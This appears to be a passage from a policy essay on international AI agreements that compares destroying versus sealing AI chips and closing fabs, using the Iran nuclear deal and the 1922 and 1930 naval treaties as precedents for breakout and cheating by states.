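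None of the three countries has tested in the atmosphere since. They achieved this durability by banning less, and both the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after 1963 than before. An AI agreement rebuilt on the same lines would need to permit some activity that gave governments most of what they wanted without bringing them much closer to the forbidden capability. Such an activity would be harder to find for AI than for nuclear weapons, since permitted research could shorten the next race.

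The collapse may have made the 1963 treaty easier to sign, because both sides had just run long series of tests and had less to learn from further explosions in the atmosphere. Two years of unrestricted AI research would instead make a new agreement between A and B harder to reach, because each would need less computing to finish and would have more to gain from restarting first.

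## What destroying chips slows down and what it leaves in place

A state that destroys its chips loses only computing power. The research, trained models and engineers remain, as do the wiring and cooling in the emptied data centres and, unless the agreement also closes them, the fabs. Losing the chips will slow a restart if the state can't train advanced AI on anything else, new chips take a long time to make, its rivals have also given up their chips, and somebody uses the delay to stop the restart.

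Scher and colleagues think that without existing chips and the supply chain behind them, "it might take a decade or more" for a country to build what it needed. They give no calculation for this estimate, which assumes that the members have dismantled the chip industry as well as the chips.

Their draft does neither, because they wanted to keep the benefits of today's models and thought a more permissive agreement would be easier to get. They concede they may not have struck the best balance.

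### Whether a state could manage without AI chips

A state with no AI chips could try to use other computers, but for now AI chips are hard to replace. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they are typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than ordinary processors. If the factor is 1,000, replacing a million AI chips would take a billion ordinary computers. If the factor is ten, ten million would be enough. A large country has that many, but they are spread across homes and offices with slow connections between them.

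Research could loosen the limit that destroying chips puts on AI development. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given capability 7.2-fold, which is about two years of normal progress at once. After another advance of that size, 100,000 chips left in permitted use could do the work of 720,000. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need far less computing, and destroying chips gives little protection against that. But a better algorithm makes every chip a state still has more powerful, so it is more dangerous if the state has a million chips in a warehouse than if it has none there.

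### How quickly fabs could replace the chips

The simplest estimate of how long it would take to replace destroyed chips is the stock of chips divided by yearly output. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. For every 10 units of computing a year earlier, there are now 26, of which 16 are new. If the world destroyed all 26 and its fabs kept producing at the past year's average rate, replacing them would take 26/16 years, or about 20 months.

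Even that estimate is too long, because output rose during the year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the growth was steady, current output is about 1.5 times the past year's average, and the replacement time falls to 13 months. If output keeps growing at that rate, it falls to nine months.

The table also includes cases in which the agreement stops production. It uses the earlier assumption that fabs take six months to resume production if they have switched to other products and 18 months if they have closed. It also assumes, optimistically, that they then return immediately to their present output.

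| AI chip production | Time to replace the world's stock |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |
| Stays at its present rate | 13 months |
| Falls to half its present rate | 26 months |
| Stops while fabs make other products | 19 months |
| Stops while fabs are closed | 31 months |
| Ends because members dismantle the supply chain | a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues |

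These replacement times are rough, but less so than estimates of the stock itself. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error in counting a company's chips affects both its total and its yearly output, so it partly cancels when the total is divided by the output. The totals include some chips that have since failed, which makes the replacement time slightly too long, while leaving out the weeks or months of installation makes it too short.

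Destroyed chips can be replaced this quickly only because production has grown so fast that most existing chips are new. If production had been flat for the three years before the agreement, the stock would equal about four years of production, minus worn-out chips. Growth has already slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023, so replacing destroyed chips may take longer in the future than it would now.

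Destroying chips would cause a shorter delay when measured by the capacity to run AI agents. Li finds that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips are particularly good at running agents. At that pace it doubles in less than six months. A state that wanted its chips mainly to run AI researchers could therefore recover sooner than one would estimate from raw computing power.

A state that breaks out of the agreement doesn't need to replace the whole stock. At Nvidia's expected 2026 output, replacing the million chips in the worked example would take just over two weeks. If fabs kept running throughout, the earlier model and national figures imply that destroying chips would lengthen an American race only from 2.6 months to 3.2, plus installation time, but a Chinese one from 6.8 months to 16. China would therefore have good reason to reject an agreement that destroyed chips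 but let fabs keep running.

### Closing the fabs

If Anyone Builds It, a website accompanying a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, sets out a draft treaty with stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for many. The treaty's drafters worry most about a country that joins, builds a chip industry while a member, and then leaves.

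They also considered a ban on making AI chips. It would remove the risk that someone diverts new chips, but the world would also lose the permitted uses of those chips. Inspectors would still have to visit the plants to check that they had closed or were making something else.

A ban would have to cover more than the fabs that make processors. According to Epoch AI's *Venkat Somala* page, the main constraint on AI chip production was advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory) in late 2024 and high-bandwidth memory through 2025. If memory plants kept running while the processor fabs were shut, a state could stockpile the scarcest part and restart production faster than the table suggests. Closing any one of these steps everywhere would still eventually stop AI chip production.

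Some of the plants that make AI chips also make phone processors. Inspectors could tell the two apart fairly easily, since AI chips have far more memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, so governments could stop AI chip production without giving up new phones. But a working phone-chip plant could probably return to making AI chips in months. To delay production by ten years, the members would have to dismantle the plants and the industry that equips them, and do without the most advanced phones and computers too. Voters would be much harder to persuade to accept that than the shredding of surplus AI chips.

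Nobody has established that the delay would be ten years even then. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including how long a country would need to produce AI chips domestically from different starting points. The best evidence for a long delay is China, which is trying to copy every step of the supply chain and, in MIRI's view, making slow progress. A country that had dismantled its own fabs would have an easier task, at least while its engineers were still around and remembered how to run them.

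No country has had the whole supply chain, though, so a state that wanted to restart would have to either persuade several others to help or learn to do their work itself. Both would take time and be hard to keep secret.

### What others do with the delay

A long delay is useful only if other states act during it. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement describes a series of responses that begins with sanctions and restrictions on assets. If those fail, states may carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. States would have a year or more to take these steps against a fab under construction, but only a few months against a reopened warehouse.

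Countries could hold back AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Barnett and Scher think such a world would stay stable only if the projects were easy to spot and damage. A new fab meets both conditions, but a government that has improved its algorithms enough to need few chips could work somewhere much harder to spot.

B could also fail to use the delay to prevent the race. If it distrusted sanctions and was afraid to attack a nuclear power, it might spend the time building its own fabs instead. The race would then start later, which would still help if safety research continued in the meantime.

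### A hidden cluster when nobody else has chips

The most serious objection to destruction is that it gives a cheater a larger advantage. If A secretly keeps 100,000 chips while B has a million under seal, A's reserve is a tenth of what B could bring back. If B had destroyed its chips instead, A would have the only large AI cluster in the world.

Suppose A secretly starts running its hidden chips and B finds out after six months. Both then restart openly, with the delays from the worked example, which are two months to reopen a sealed stock or 18 months for fabs to deliver new chips. The table shows how many months after A's secret start each finishes.

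| Computing needed | Declared chips of each state | A finishes | B finishes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | destroyed | 9.6 | 30 | 21 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 million sealed | 8.1 | 9.0 | about 3 weeks |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | destroyed | 39 | 44 | 4.5 months |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1 million sealed | 16 | 18 | 1.6 months |

For a 10²⁷ FLOP target, A has already done over 60% of the work when B catches it cheating. If the declared chips were destroyed, B cannot respond in kind, because A will finish more than a year before B's fabs deliver their first chip. If they were stored under seal instead, B finishes at nine months. A still finishes slightly earlier because it can reopen its own million chips when B does, but it would finish after B if it used only its hidden chips.

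At 10²⁸ FLOP the hidden cluster matters much less. When B discovers it, A has done only 6% of the computing, and after destruction both states need more than three years to finish. Most of A's eventual computing comes from new chips, which B can make too. B also has most of those three years to stop A by other means.

A might not get that far even if nobody noticed. The hidden chips alone would need eight years to do 10²⁸ FLOP, and they would wear out along the way. If 10% of them failed each year and A couldn't replace them, the run would take nearly 18 years, and at 12% a year it would never finish.

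Hiding them would be difficult as well. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents was the largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The chips would draw about 70 megawatts, and the site would typically use about twice that. A could spread the chips over a hundred smaller sites, which would be harder to find, but the chips would then spend more time waiting for data from each other.

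The objection therefore depends on how much computing the forbidden capability takes, which secret research could reduce while the chips are in storage. It also depends on what B fears, since a sealed stock wouldn't protect B from a system that A couldn't control. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total.

Destruction might also lead more states to cheat. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A government that believes this has a strong motive to hide a reserve before destruction starts. If both did, each would still have a stockpile, but without seals, inspectors or a reliable estimate of its size. A storage rule would give them less reason to cheat, because they could keep a reserve legally.

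### A state outside the agreement

A country that never joined the agreement could cause the same problem openly. If the members had destroyed their chips, even a modest stock in that country would be the largest left, and the members would have no chips to race against it.

MIRI proposes keeping countries outside the coalition from having many chips. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would control nearly every step of chip production, and an outsider's existing chips would gradually break down or become obsolete. MIRI concedes that outsiders could keep improving algorithms, but thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to make up the difference that way.

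Export controls on a country outside the agreement work only as long as the suppliers stay in the coalition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that shared export controls seem difficult to protect against a country that later decides to break them. A member with fabs could leave and sell chips to the outsider when the remaining members had none in reserve. Members would be safer if they brought other countries' large stocks into the agreement before destroying their own.

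However, having chips might not help members respond better to an outsider's project. MIRI expects that states facing such a project would try to sabotage it, but that states with their own hardware might join the race instead if they doubted that sabotage would work. Members without chips couldn't race, so they would have to concentrate on stopping the project. This is an advantage if the technology is likely to escape control, but if it isn't, the members may have given up their best protection against a hostile state that succeeds in building it.

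### The cost of destroying useful chips

Chips are also scarce and valuable. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion.

This is a good argument for leaving chips in monitored use but a weak one for sealing them, since a chip in a locked warehouse serves no customers either. Compared with sealing a chip, destroying it loses only the option to use it later, and the value of that option falls quickly while the industry keeps improving. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If that continued for five years, computing power that now costs $31 billion would cost about $4 billion, and the owner of a sealed stock would also have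 paid to guard it for those five years.

Storing chips makes the most economic sense under a production ban, because no cheaper replacements arrive once the fabs close. A sealed stock also does the most to shorten a race under such a ban, so governments would be keenest to keep their chips when destroying them would cause the longest delay.

### Governments that want a way back

Some governments might refuse to join an agreement that they couldn't reverse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, as perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty ran for 15 years, and either side could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. A similar clause would be much more useful to a state with sealed chips than to one without any. The state with sealed chips could be running them two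 months after leaving, while the other might wait a year and a half for its first delivery.

One reply is that B also loses its quick way back into the race. A's government might welcome that exchange if it fears B more than it trusts its own ability to race. It would need good evidence that B had destroyed all its chips rather than hiding some.

A strict agreement also wouldn't let a departing member keep its chips. Under MIRI's proposal, a departing member would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and would still face sanctions or sabotage afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. A state that accepted those terms would already have given up most of its legal right to keep chips as a hedge. But it could ignore the terms more easily if it had a warehouse full of working chips, and its negotiators would know that.

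Fabs that make phone chips are a slower hedge against the agreement failing, and they might be enough for the United States or China. Most countries have no such fabs, so destroying their chips would be close to permanent. If the agreement failed, they would have to trust their suppliers to sell them new ones.

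## Regimes that stored some equipment and destroyed the rest

Some governments that wanted to be able to rebuild their capabilities have settled for keeping part of their equipment and giving up the rest. Iran did this under its 2015 nuclear deal, and so did the naval powers under the treaties of 1922 and 1930. Both arrangements later collapsed. Comparing stored and destroyed equipment within each arrangement is fairer than comparing one treaty with another, because the same governments owned both kinds of equipment and went through the same crisis.

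### What Iran stored, shipped out and filled with concrete

Iran had two possible routes to a bomb. The first was to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations use uranium enriched to about 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. The second route was plutonium from a heavy-water reactor at Arak, which Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* describes as nearly complete when the deal took effect.

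Iran made the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. *Annex I*, the technical part of the text published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), treats each kind of equipment differently.

Under the deal, Iran would cut its centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to about 6,100, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Of these, 5,060 would keep enriching uranium at a plant in Natanz. Another 1,044 would stay at Fordow, an underground site where the deal banned enrichment for 15 years. Iran would store the surplus machines under continuous IAEA monitoring in Hall B at Natanz, the plant where many of them had been running.

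The rules for enriched uranium were stricter. Iran could keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, and had to dilute the rest or sell it abroad. In December 2015 a ship took more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia. At Arak, Iran had to remove the calandria, the reactor's core vessel, and fill its openings with concrete. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (16 January 2016) confirmed that Iran had done all this.

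Iran's opponents could also reverse their concessions. The United States waived many of its sanctions without repealing them, and the UN Security Council kept a procedure for restoring its own sanctions within 30 days, which no permanent member could veto.

### How much the stored centrifuges mattered on paper

Nuclear breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It corresponds roughly to the race length for AI chips. A summary from Senator Manchin's office gives the official estimate as two to three months before the Iran nuclear deal and at least a year during the deal's first decade.

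David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, thought Iran should ideally destroy its surplus centrifuges. Before the deal, he warned that reinstalling them would lead to "very short breakout times, far less than a year", according to The Tower. In 2015 his institute estimated that Iran could cut its breakout time to about seven months by bringing back its stored IR-2m centrifuges. Iran had about 1,000 of these advanced machines.

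A rough calculation gives a similar answer. An IR-2m enriches uranium about as fast as five of the older IR-1s, so adding 1,000 of them would roughly double the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s still running. That would cut a 12-month run to six months, plus installation time. Adding the 12,000 or so stored IR-1s as well would cut it to under three months, but Iran would have had to reconnect them all first. The deal slowed that by requiring Iran to remove pipes, valves and electrical equipment along with the machines.

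### What came back after 2018

President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, and the American sanctions were back by November. Iran kept to the limits for almost 14 months after the withdrawal. It then broke them in steps, usually about 60 days apart, and said it would reverse each step if it got the promised economic benefits.

| Item | Treatment by January 2016 | What happened after the US withdrawal |
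|---|---|---|
| 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow | left in place without uranium | enriching within days of Iran's announcement in November 2019 |
| Two test cascades of 164 machines | stored in Hall B | Iran announced their return in September 2019 and had them running by early 2020 |
| About 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges | stored in Hall B | a similar number installed underground at Natanz by late summer 2021 |
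| Enriched uranium | shipped abroad or diluted | over the limit from July 2019, and back to roughly its old weight by early 2025 |
| Arak reactor core | filled with concrete | no working reactor by June 2025 |

The order is what an advocate of destruction would predict. But the dates are a poor guide to how fast Iran could have moved, because it was trying to pressure European governments and had reasons to go slowly. The time between a decision and its result is a better guide, and it was days for machines still connected at Fordow and months for those in Hall B.

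Iran also rebuilt its uranium stock sooner than the weight suggests, because some of the new uranium was much closer to weapons grade than the much heavier stock it had given up. In September 2021 the total stock was 2,441.3 kg, down 799.7 kg since May. It fell because Iran was turning uranium enriched to 2% into uranium enriched to 5%, according to an explanation Punja quotes in *IAEA again highlights Iranian nuclear concerns*. Iran had also started enriching to 20% that January and to 60% in April, far above anything it had made before the deal.

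Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium by 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). If enriched further, the 60% material would be enough for about ten bombs. In 2023, a senior Pentagon official had already estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

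Iran could replace the uranium because it still had centrifuges and could make more. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) attributed Iran's growing capacity to make weapons-grade uranium to larger uranium stocks and more advanced centrifuges. Most of the advanced centrifuges were new. Iran had nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed by June 2025, about a third of them IR-1s, and at most about 1,000 of the advanced ones could have been IR-2ms from Hall B. Iran did not reinstall most of its stored IR-1s.

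Albright was right that Iran would reinstall stored machines, but destroying them would have made less difference than his warning implied. It would have denied Iran a quick start in 2019–21, though by 2025 the factories mattered far more than the stored machines. Similarly, destroying AI chips while fabs keep running hardly lengthens an American race.

The choice of what to store also wasn't random, because the negotiators were readier to leave Iran with old IR-1 centrifuges than with a large stock of enriched uranium or a reactor suited to making plutonium. Part of the gap between the centrifuges and the reactor would have existed whatever the deal had required, because reconnecting a machine is easier than building a reactor.

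### The spare tubes for Arak

In January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for the Arak reactor. The negotiators had made Iran fill the original tubes with concrete, and he said Iran hadn't mentioned the spares because it would have had to fill those too.

If Salehi was telling the truth, Iran had preserved part of its ability to rebuild the reactor, even though the IAEA had correctly confirmed that the old core was useless. But he had a motive to exaggerate, because hardliners had attacked him for pouring concrete into a prized reactor. Even with the tubes, Iran would still have needed a new vessel to hold them, fuel, and years of construction.

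The reactor was still under construction when Israel bombed it in June 2025, more than nine years after the concrete went in. The concrete was not the only likely reason for the delay. The deal also offered Iran foreign help to build a redesigned reactor that would produce much less plutonium, and Iran never openly returned to the old design. In 2020 the United States made the redesign harder by ending the sanctions waivers that had protected foreign companies working on it. By 2021 Iran also had a faster route to weapons material through uranium, so it had little reason to hurry.

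For AI chips, Salehi's story is mainly a warning about incomplete inventories. The negotiators would have needed a record of what Iran had bought as well as what it had installed. Similarly, an inspector can certify that a state has shredded 100,000 chips without knowing whether it had 100,000 or 120,000.

### Bombing and the return of sanctions

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). That is more than Iran had before the deal, under which it put centrifuges in storage.

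But nobody watched the centrifuges being destroyed either. Inspectors had already lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021. That September, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) warned that inspectors were becoming less able to detect Iran moving equipment to undeclared sites. After the bombing, Iran suspended all cooperation. It later let inspectors back into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power station, but not the bombed ones.

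Britain, France and Germany started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later, as fast as the deal intended. But Iran had first broken the uranium limit six years earlier, and the three governments had preferred to keep negotiating in the meantime. A state with a sealed stock of chips might hesitate in the same way. Even if a rival knew that the state could reopen the stock in two months, it couldn't infer from that when, or whether, the state would decide to.

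Iran ended a new inspection agreement in November 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. That June, the United States and Iran drafted a memorandum. According to American officials cited in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. The United States would again have been able to restore its sanctions, while Iran would have lost the work it had put into enriching its uranium.

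Five months later, Iran and the United States still disagreed about Iran's enriched uranium. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that the security chief had again said it would not go abroad. On 21 November, webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

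Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much of the programme is left. The highly enriched uranium is still unaccounted for (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

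Some centrifuges may also have survived. Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of them into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, in autumn 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). Israel has an interest in making the threat look large, but *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez 2026) finds more building work there in 2026 than in any earlier year. Iran said in 2020 that the site would hold a plant for assembling advanced centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* puts the planned output at several thousand a year.

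In 2016 inspectors had a smaller Iranian programme to watch and knew almost exactly where it was. Bombing destroyed far more equipment than the deal did, but left the other governments much less sure how quickly Iran could restart.

### Warships scrapped by name

The naval treaties are a better match for an agreement between the United States and China, because they bound rivals of comparable strength. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the first in Washington in February 1922. It limited their total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 and stopped most new construction for ten years.

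Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships, built or unfinished, totalling almost 1.9 million tons. The final treaty listed by name the ships that each country could keep. A navy had to make most of the others unfit for war within six months of the treaty taking effect and finish scrapping them within 18. It could sink them, break them up or, in a few cases, use them as targets. No inspectors checked that this was done, though battleships were hard to hide.

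A few ships were not scrapped. Japan kept *Mikasa*, its flagship in the 1904–05 war with Russia, as a memorial on condition that it set the hull in concrete. The ship is still in Yokosuka. The United States and Japan could each finish two of their cancelled warships as aircraft carriers. Japan's two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

Navies also kept guns after giving up the ships meant to carry them. The United States planned to put stored 16-inch guns on its Iowa-class battleships, then found that they wouldn't fit the new turrets and had to design another gun. Britain reused old 15-inch turrets to save time on the battleship *Vanguard*, but didn't finish the ship until 1946. A state that shredded its AI chips but kept the servers and cables could have similar trouble, since newer chips might need different servers and cables.

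### Hiei

In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to extend the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936 and to give up nine more old ones. Each country could keep one of the nine as a disarmed training ship. Britain chose *Iron Duke*, the United States *Wyoming* and Japan *Hiei*, a battlecruiser from 1914.

Japan removed one of *Hiei*'s four main turrets, its side armour and enough boilers to cut its top speed to 18 knots. The ship stayed in service with a crew, and the emperor used it at naval reviews. So it was more like a chip in monitored use than one in a warehouse, although it had lost much of its fighting ability.

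Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. *Hiei* entered dry dock at Kure in late November 1936, five weeks before the limits expired. The rebuilt ship was ready on 31 January 1940, with a full set of turrets and a speed of nearly 30 knots. The table compares this rebuild with Japan's work on *Hiei*'s three sister ships, which it had never disarmed, and on its two new battleships.

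| Ship | Work | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Haruna* | modernisation | August 1933 – September 1934 | 14 |
| *Kirishima* | modernisation | November 1934 – June 1936 | 19 |
| *Kongō* | modernisation | June 1935 – January 1937 | 19 |
| *Hiei* | rearmament and modernisation | November 1936 – January 1940 | 38 |
| *Yamato* | new construction | November 1937 – December 1941 | 49 |
| *Musashi* | new construction | March 1938 – August 1942 | 52 |

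Rebuilding *Hiei* took 11 months less than building *Yamato*. Japan could also start sooner because *Hiei*'s hull already existed, so it had *Hiei* almost two years before *Yamato*. But *Hiei* was a much weaker ship, about half the size.

Disarming *Hiei* seems to have delayed its return to service by up to two years, judging by how long work on its sister ships took. That is probably an overestimate, because the sisters had already had a modernisation in the 1920s that *Hiei* missed, and Japan also used *Hiei* to try out features for *Yamato*. So having a partly dismantled weapon gave Japan some advantage over starting from nothing, but not a large one, whereas a sealed chip would need far less work to put back into use.

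The speed of a country's shipyards mattered at least as much. The United States started building the battleship *Washington* in June 1938 and had it in service 35 months later, which was less time than Japan took to restore an old battleship.

Britain and the United States never rebuilt their training ships. *Iron Duke* became a depot ship at Scapa Flow. *Wyoming* trained gunners throughout the Second World War, and in 1944 the navy replaced its last big guns with smaller ones. All three governments had the same option on the same terms, but only Japan, which wanted to overturn the limits, used it. Japan had more reason to, since it had the smallest fleet of the three and its disarmed ship was faster than the other two. Three ships are too few to support broad conclusions, but they show that reserves that are equal on paper can be much more useful to one owner than to another.

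*Hiei* sailed with the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor. American forces sank it off Guadalcanal in November 1942.

### How other navies responded to Japan's exit

Japan's notice gave its rivals two years to prepare. They used part of that time to look for a replacement agreement, but Japan walked out of the talks in January 1936. In March the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without it. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan or Italy hadn't accepted the gun limit by April 1937.

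Britain started two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the old limits expired, and three more by the end of July. It kept to 14-inch guns because changing the design would have caused delay. The United States used the clause allowing larger guns and chose 16-inch guns for the battleships it began that October.

Meanwhile, Japan was building the battleship *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, behind screens. In February 1938 the other three governments asked Japan to confirm that it wasn't exceeding 35,000 tons, and it refused. That June the three governments raised their own limit to 45,000 tons without knowing how big the Japanese ships were.

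This was a kind of cascade, but it moved slowly and the powers involved tried to contain it. The first new American battleship entered service more than four years after the limits ended. If the powers had kept their surplus battleships in storage, they could probably have had many back in service within that time, though some would have been nearly 30 years old. The other navies don't seem to have responded much to *Hiei* itself, and were worried about the ships Japan might be building.

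Japan's exit was only one of the causes. Italy had started two large battleships in 1934 and France one in 1935, and Germany was rearming, so Britain would probably have built several ships in 1937 even if Japan had stayed in the treaty.

### Whether fleets caught up after the limits ended

Some people expect a pause in AI development to end in a burst of catch-up growth, because everything needed for progress except the forbidden step would keep improving during the pause. They cite the American navy as one historical example. The United States entered World War II in 1941 with seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier, and built about 140 more by 1945, mostly escort carriers. According to one set of figures, its total naval tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

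Sceptics reply that these tonnage figures are too unreliable to use, since they mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. They also show no comparable pattern for most other great powers. The obvious reason a navy grew in 1941–45 is that its country was at war.

The construction dates support the sceptics. The carrier limits expired at the end of 1936, but the United States started only one large carrier in the next four years, in September 1939. The large increase in shipbuilding came after the Two-Ocean Navy Act of July 1940, which Congress passed a month after France fell. If the end of the limits had caused this increase, it should have started sooner.

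American battleship construction doesn't show catch-up growth either, although the treaties had restricted battleships most tightly. The United States completed ten between 1941 and 1944. In 1916, before any limits, Congress authorised 16 battleships and battlecruisers and wanted work on all of them to begin within three years.

Britain in 1937 is a better example for the other side. It had started only two battleships in the 14 years after the Washington treaty, then began a burst of building in 1937 with five battleships and four large carriers. But it never made up for the ships it would probably have built without the treaties, and the industry needed to build them had shrunk because of the ban. Britain was so short of armour plate that it ordered some from Czechoslovakia for its new carriers.

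Aircraft are better evidence for catch-up growth than ships are, because the treaties did not limit aircraft. Navies replaced biplanes with faster monoplanes that could carry heavier bombs, so a carrier could do much more damage in 1941 than a ship of the same size could in 1922. Better algorithms could similarly increase what a limited stock of AI chips can do.

### Equipment that ages slowly

When Japan decided to rebuild *Hiei*, the ship was 22 years old and still worth the effort. Centrifuges become obsolete faster. Iran's stored IR-1s were each about a fifth as productive as an IR-2m, and Iran mostly preferred to build new machines.

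AI chips would fall that far behind in about four years if computing power per dollar kept growing at the rate Epoch AI estimates. After ten years in storage, a million of today's chips would have only as much computing power as about 19,000 new chips at the same price each. They would be nearly worthless as insurance for the government that stored them, unless the agreement had also closed the fabs.

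## Arrangements between full storage and full destruction

Chips that lose most of their value within a few years are easier to bargain away than battleships were, so A and B might agree to something between storing all their surplus chips under seal and destroying them all. They could destroy part of the stock, attach conditions to leaving the agreement, or give each state a way to disable the other's chips.

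### Destroying a share of the chips

The simplest compromise is for both states to destroy the same percentage of their chips once AI reaches an agreed level. It is much easier to verify that chips have been destroyed than to verify that running chips do only permitted work. Supporters concede that a well-run comprehensive agreement would be better, since it would leave more chips for safety research and ordinary business.

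Each state would still need to know roughly how many chips the other had. Supporters think intelligence agencies could probably estimate a rival's total to within 5%, because few companies have so far had a reason to hide their purchases. Public estimates are much further apart, and two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 50%. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that US government sources put Huawei's capacity in one year at 200,000 chips, while others projected 700,000 or more by counting parts that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through other companies.

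These errors matter more as the states destroy more. Suppose a state declares N chips, hides another H and destroys a fraction f of the declared ones. It keeps (1 − f)·N + H chips, which is more than the agreement allows by a proportion of

H / ((1 − f)·N).

If H is 5% of N, the state ends up with 10% too many chips after destroying half, 25% too many after destroying 80%, and 50% too many after destroying 90%.

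Suppose that one state declares 10 million H100-equivalents and a smaller rival declares 4 million, and that each destroys 80%. They keep 2 million and 800,000, so the larger state still has two and a half times as many. But if the smaller state also has 1 million undeclared chips, its total is 1.8 million, and the larger state's advantage almost disappears. If the larger state has the undeclared chips instead, its total is 3 million, nearly four times its rival's.

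The table shows how many months each race lasts if both restart on the same day and need 10²⁸ FLOP. The declared chips take two months to reopen, and the hidden ones are already installed.

| Who hides 1 million chips | Larger state, before destruction | Smaller state, before destruction | Larger state, after | Smaller state, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 14.0 |
| Larger state | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 14.0 |
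| Smaller state | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

The smaller state loses the race before the destruction, even with its hidden chips, but wins it afterwards. It pulls ahead once the two states have destroyed about three-quarters of their declared stocks, so with this much doubt about the count, the larger state would be unwise to destroy much more than half.

A million working chips would be very hard to hide. If they were in crates and took two months to install, the smaller state would finish in 7.3 months and narrowly lose. But doubt about a million chips is realistic, since the range of estimates for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is wider than that.

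Partial destruction slows the race much more than it slows a cascade. In the earlier example, each of the five states waited for the previous one's chips to start running, which takes two months whether a warehouse holds all of its original chips or a fifth of them. The states would also have to limit chip production, because at the present rate the world's fabs could replace 80% of the stock in about ten months.

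A second round would be harder to negotiate. After a collapse and two years of unrestricted research, the larger state would have to cut its 2 million chips to about 220,000 to restore the same running time. If the smaller state still had its million secret chips, it would then have over four times as many as the larger state.

### Leaving with notice

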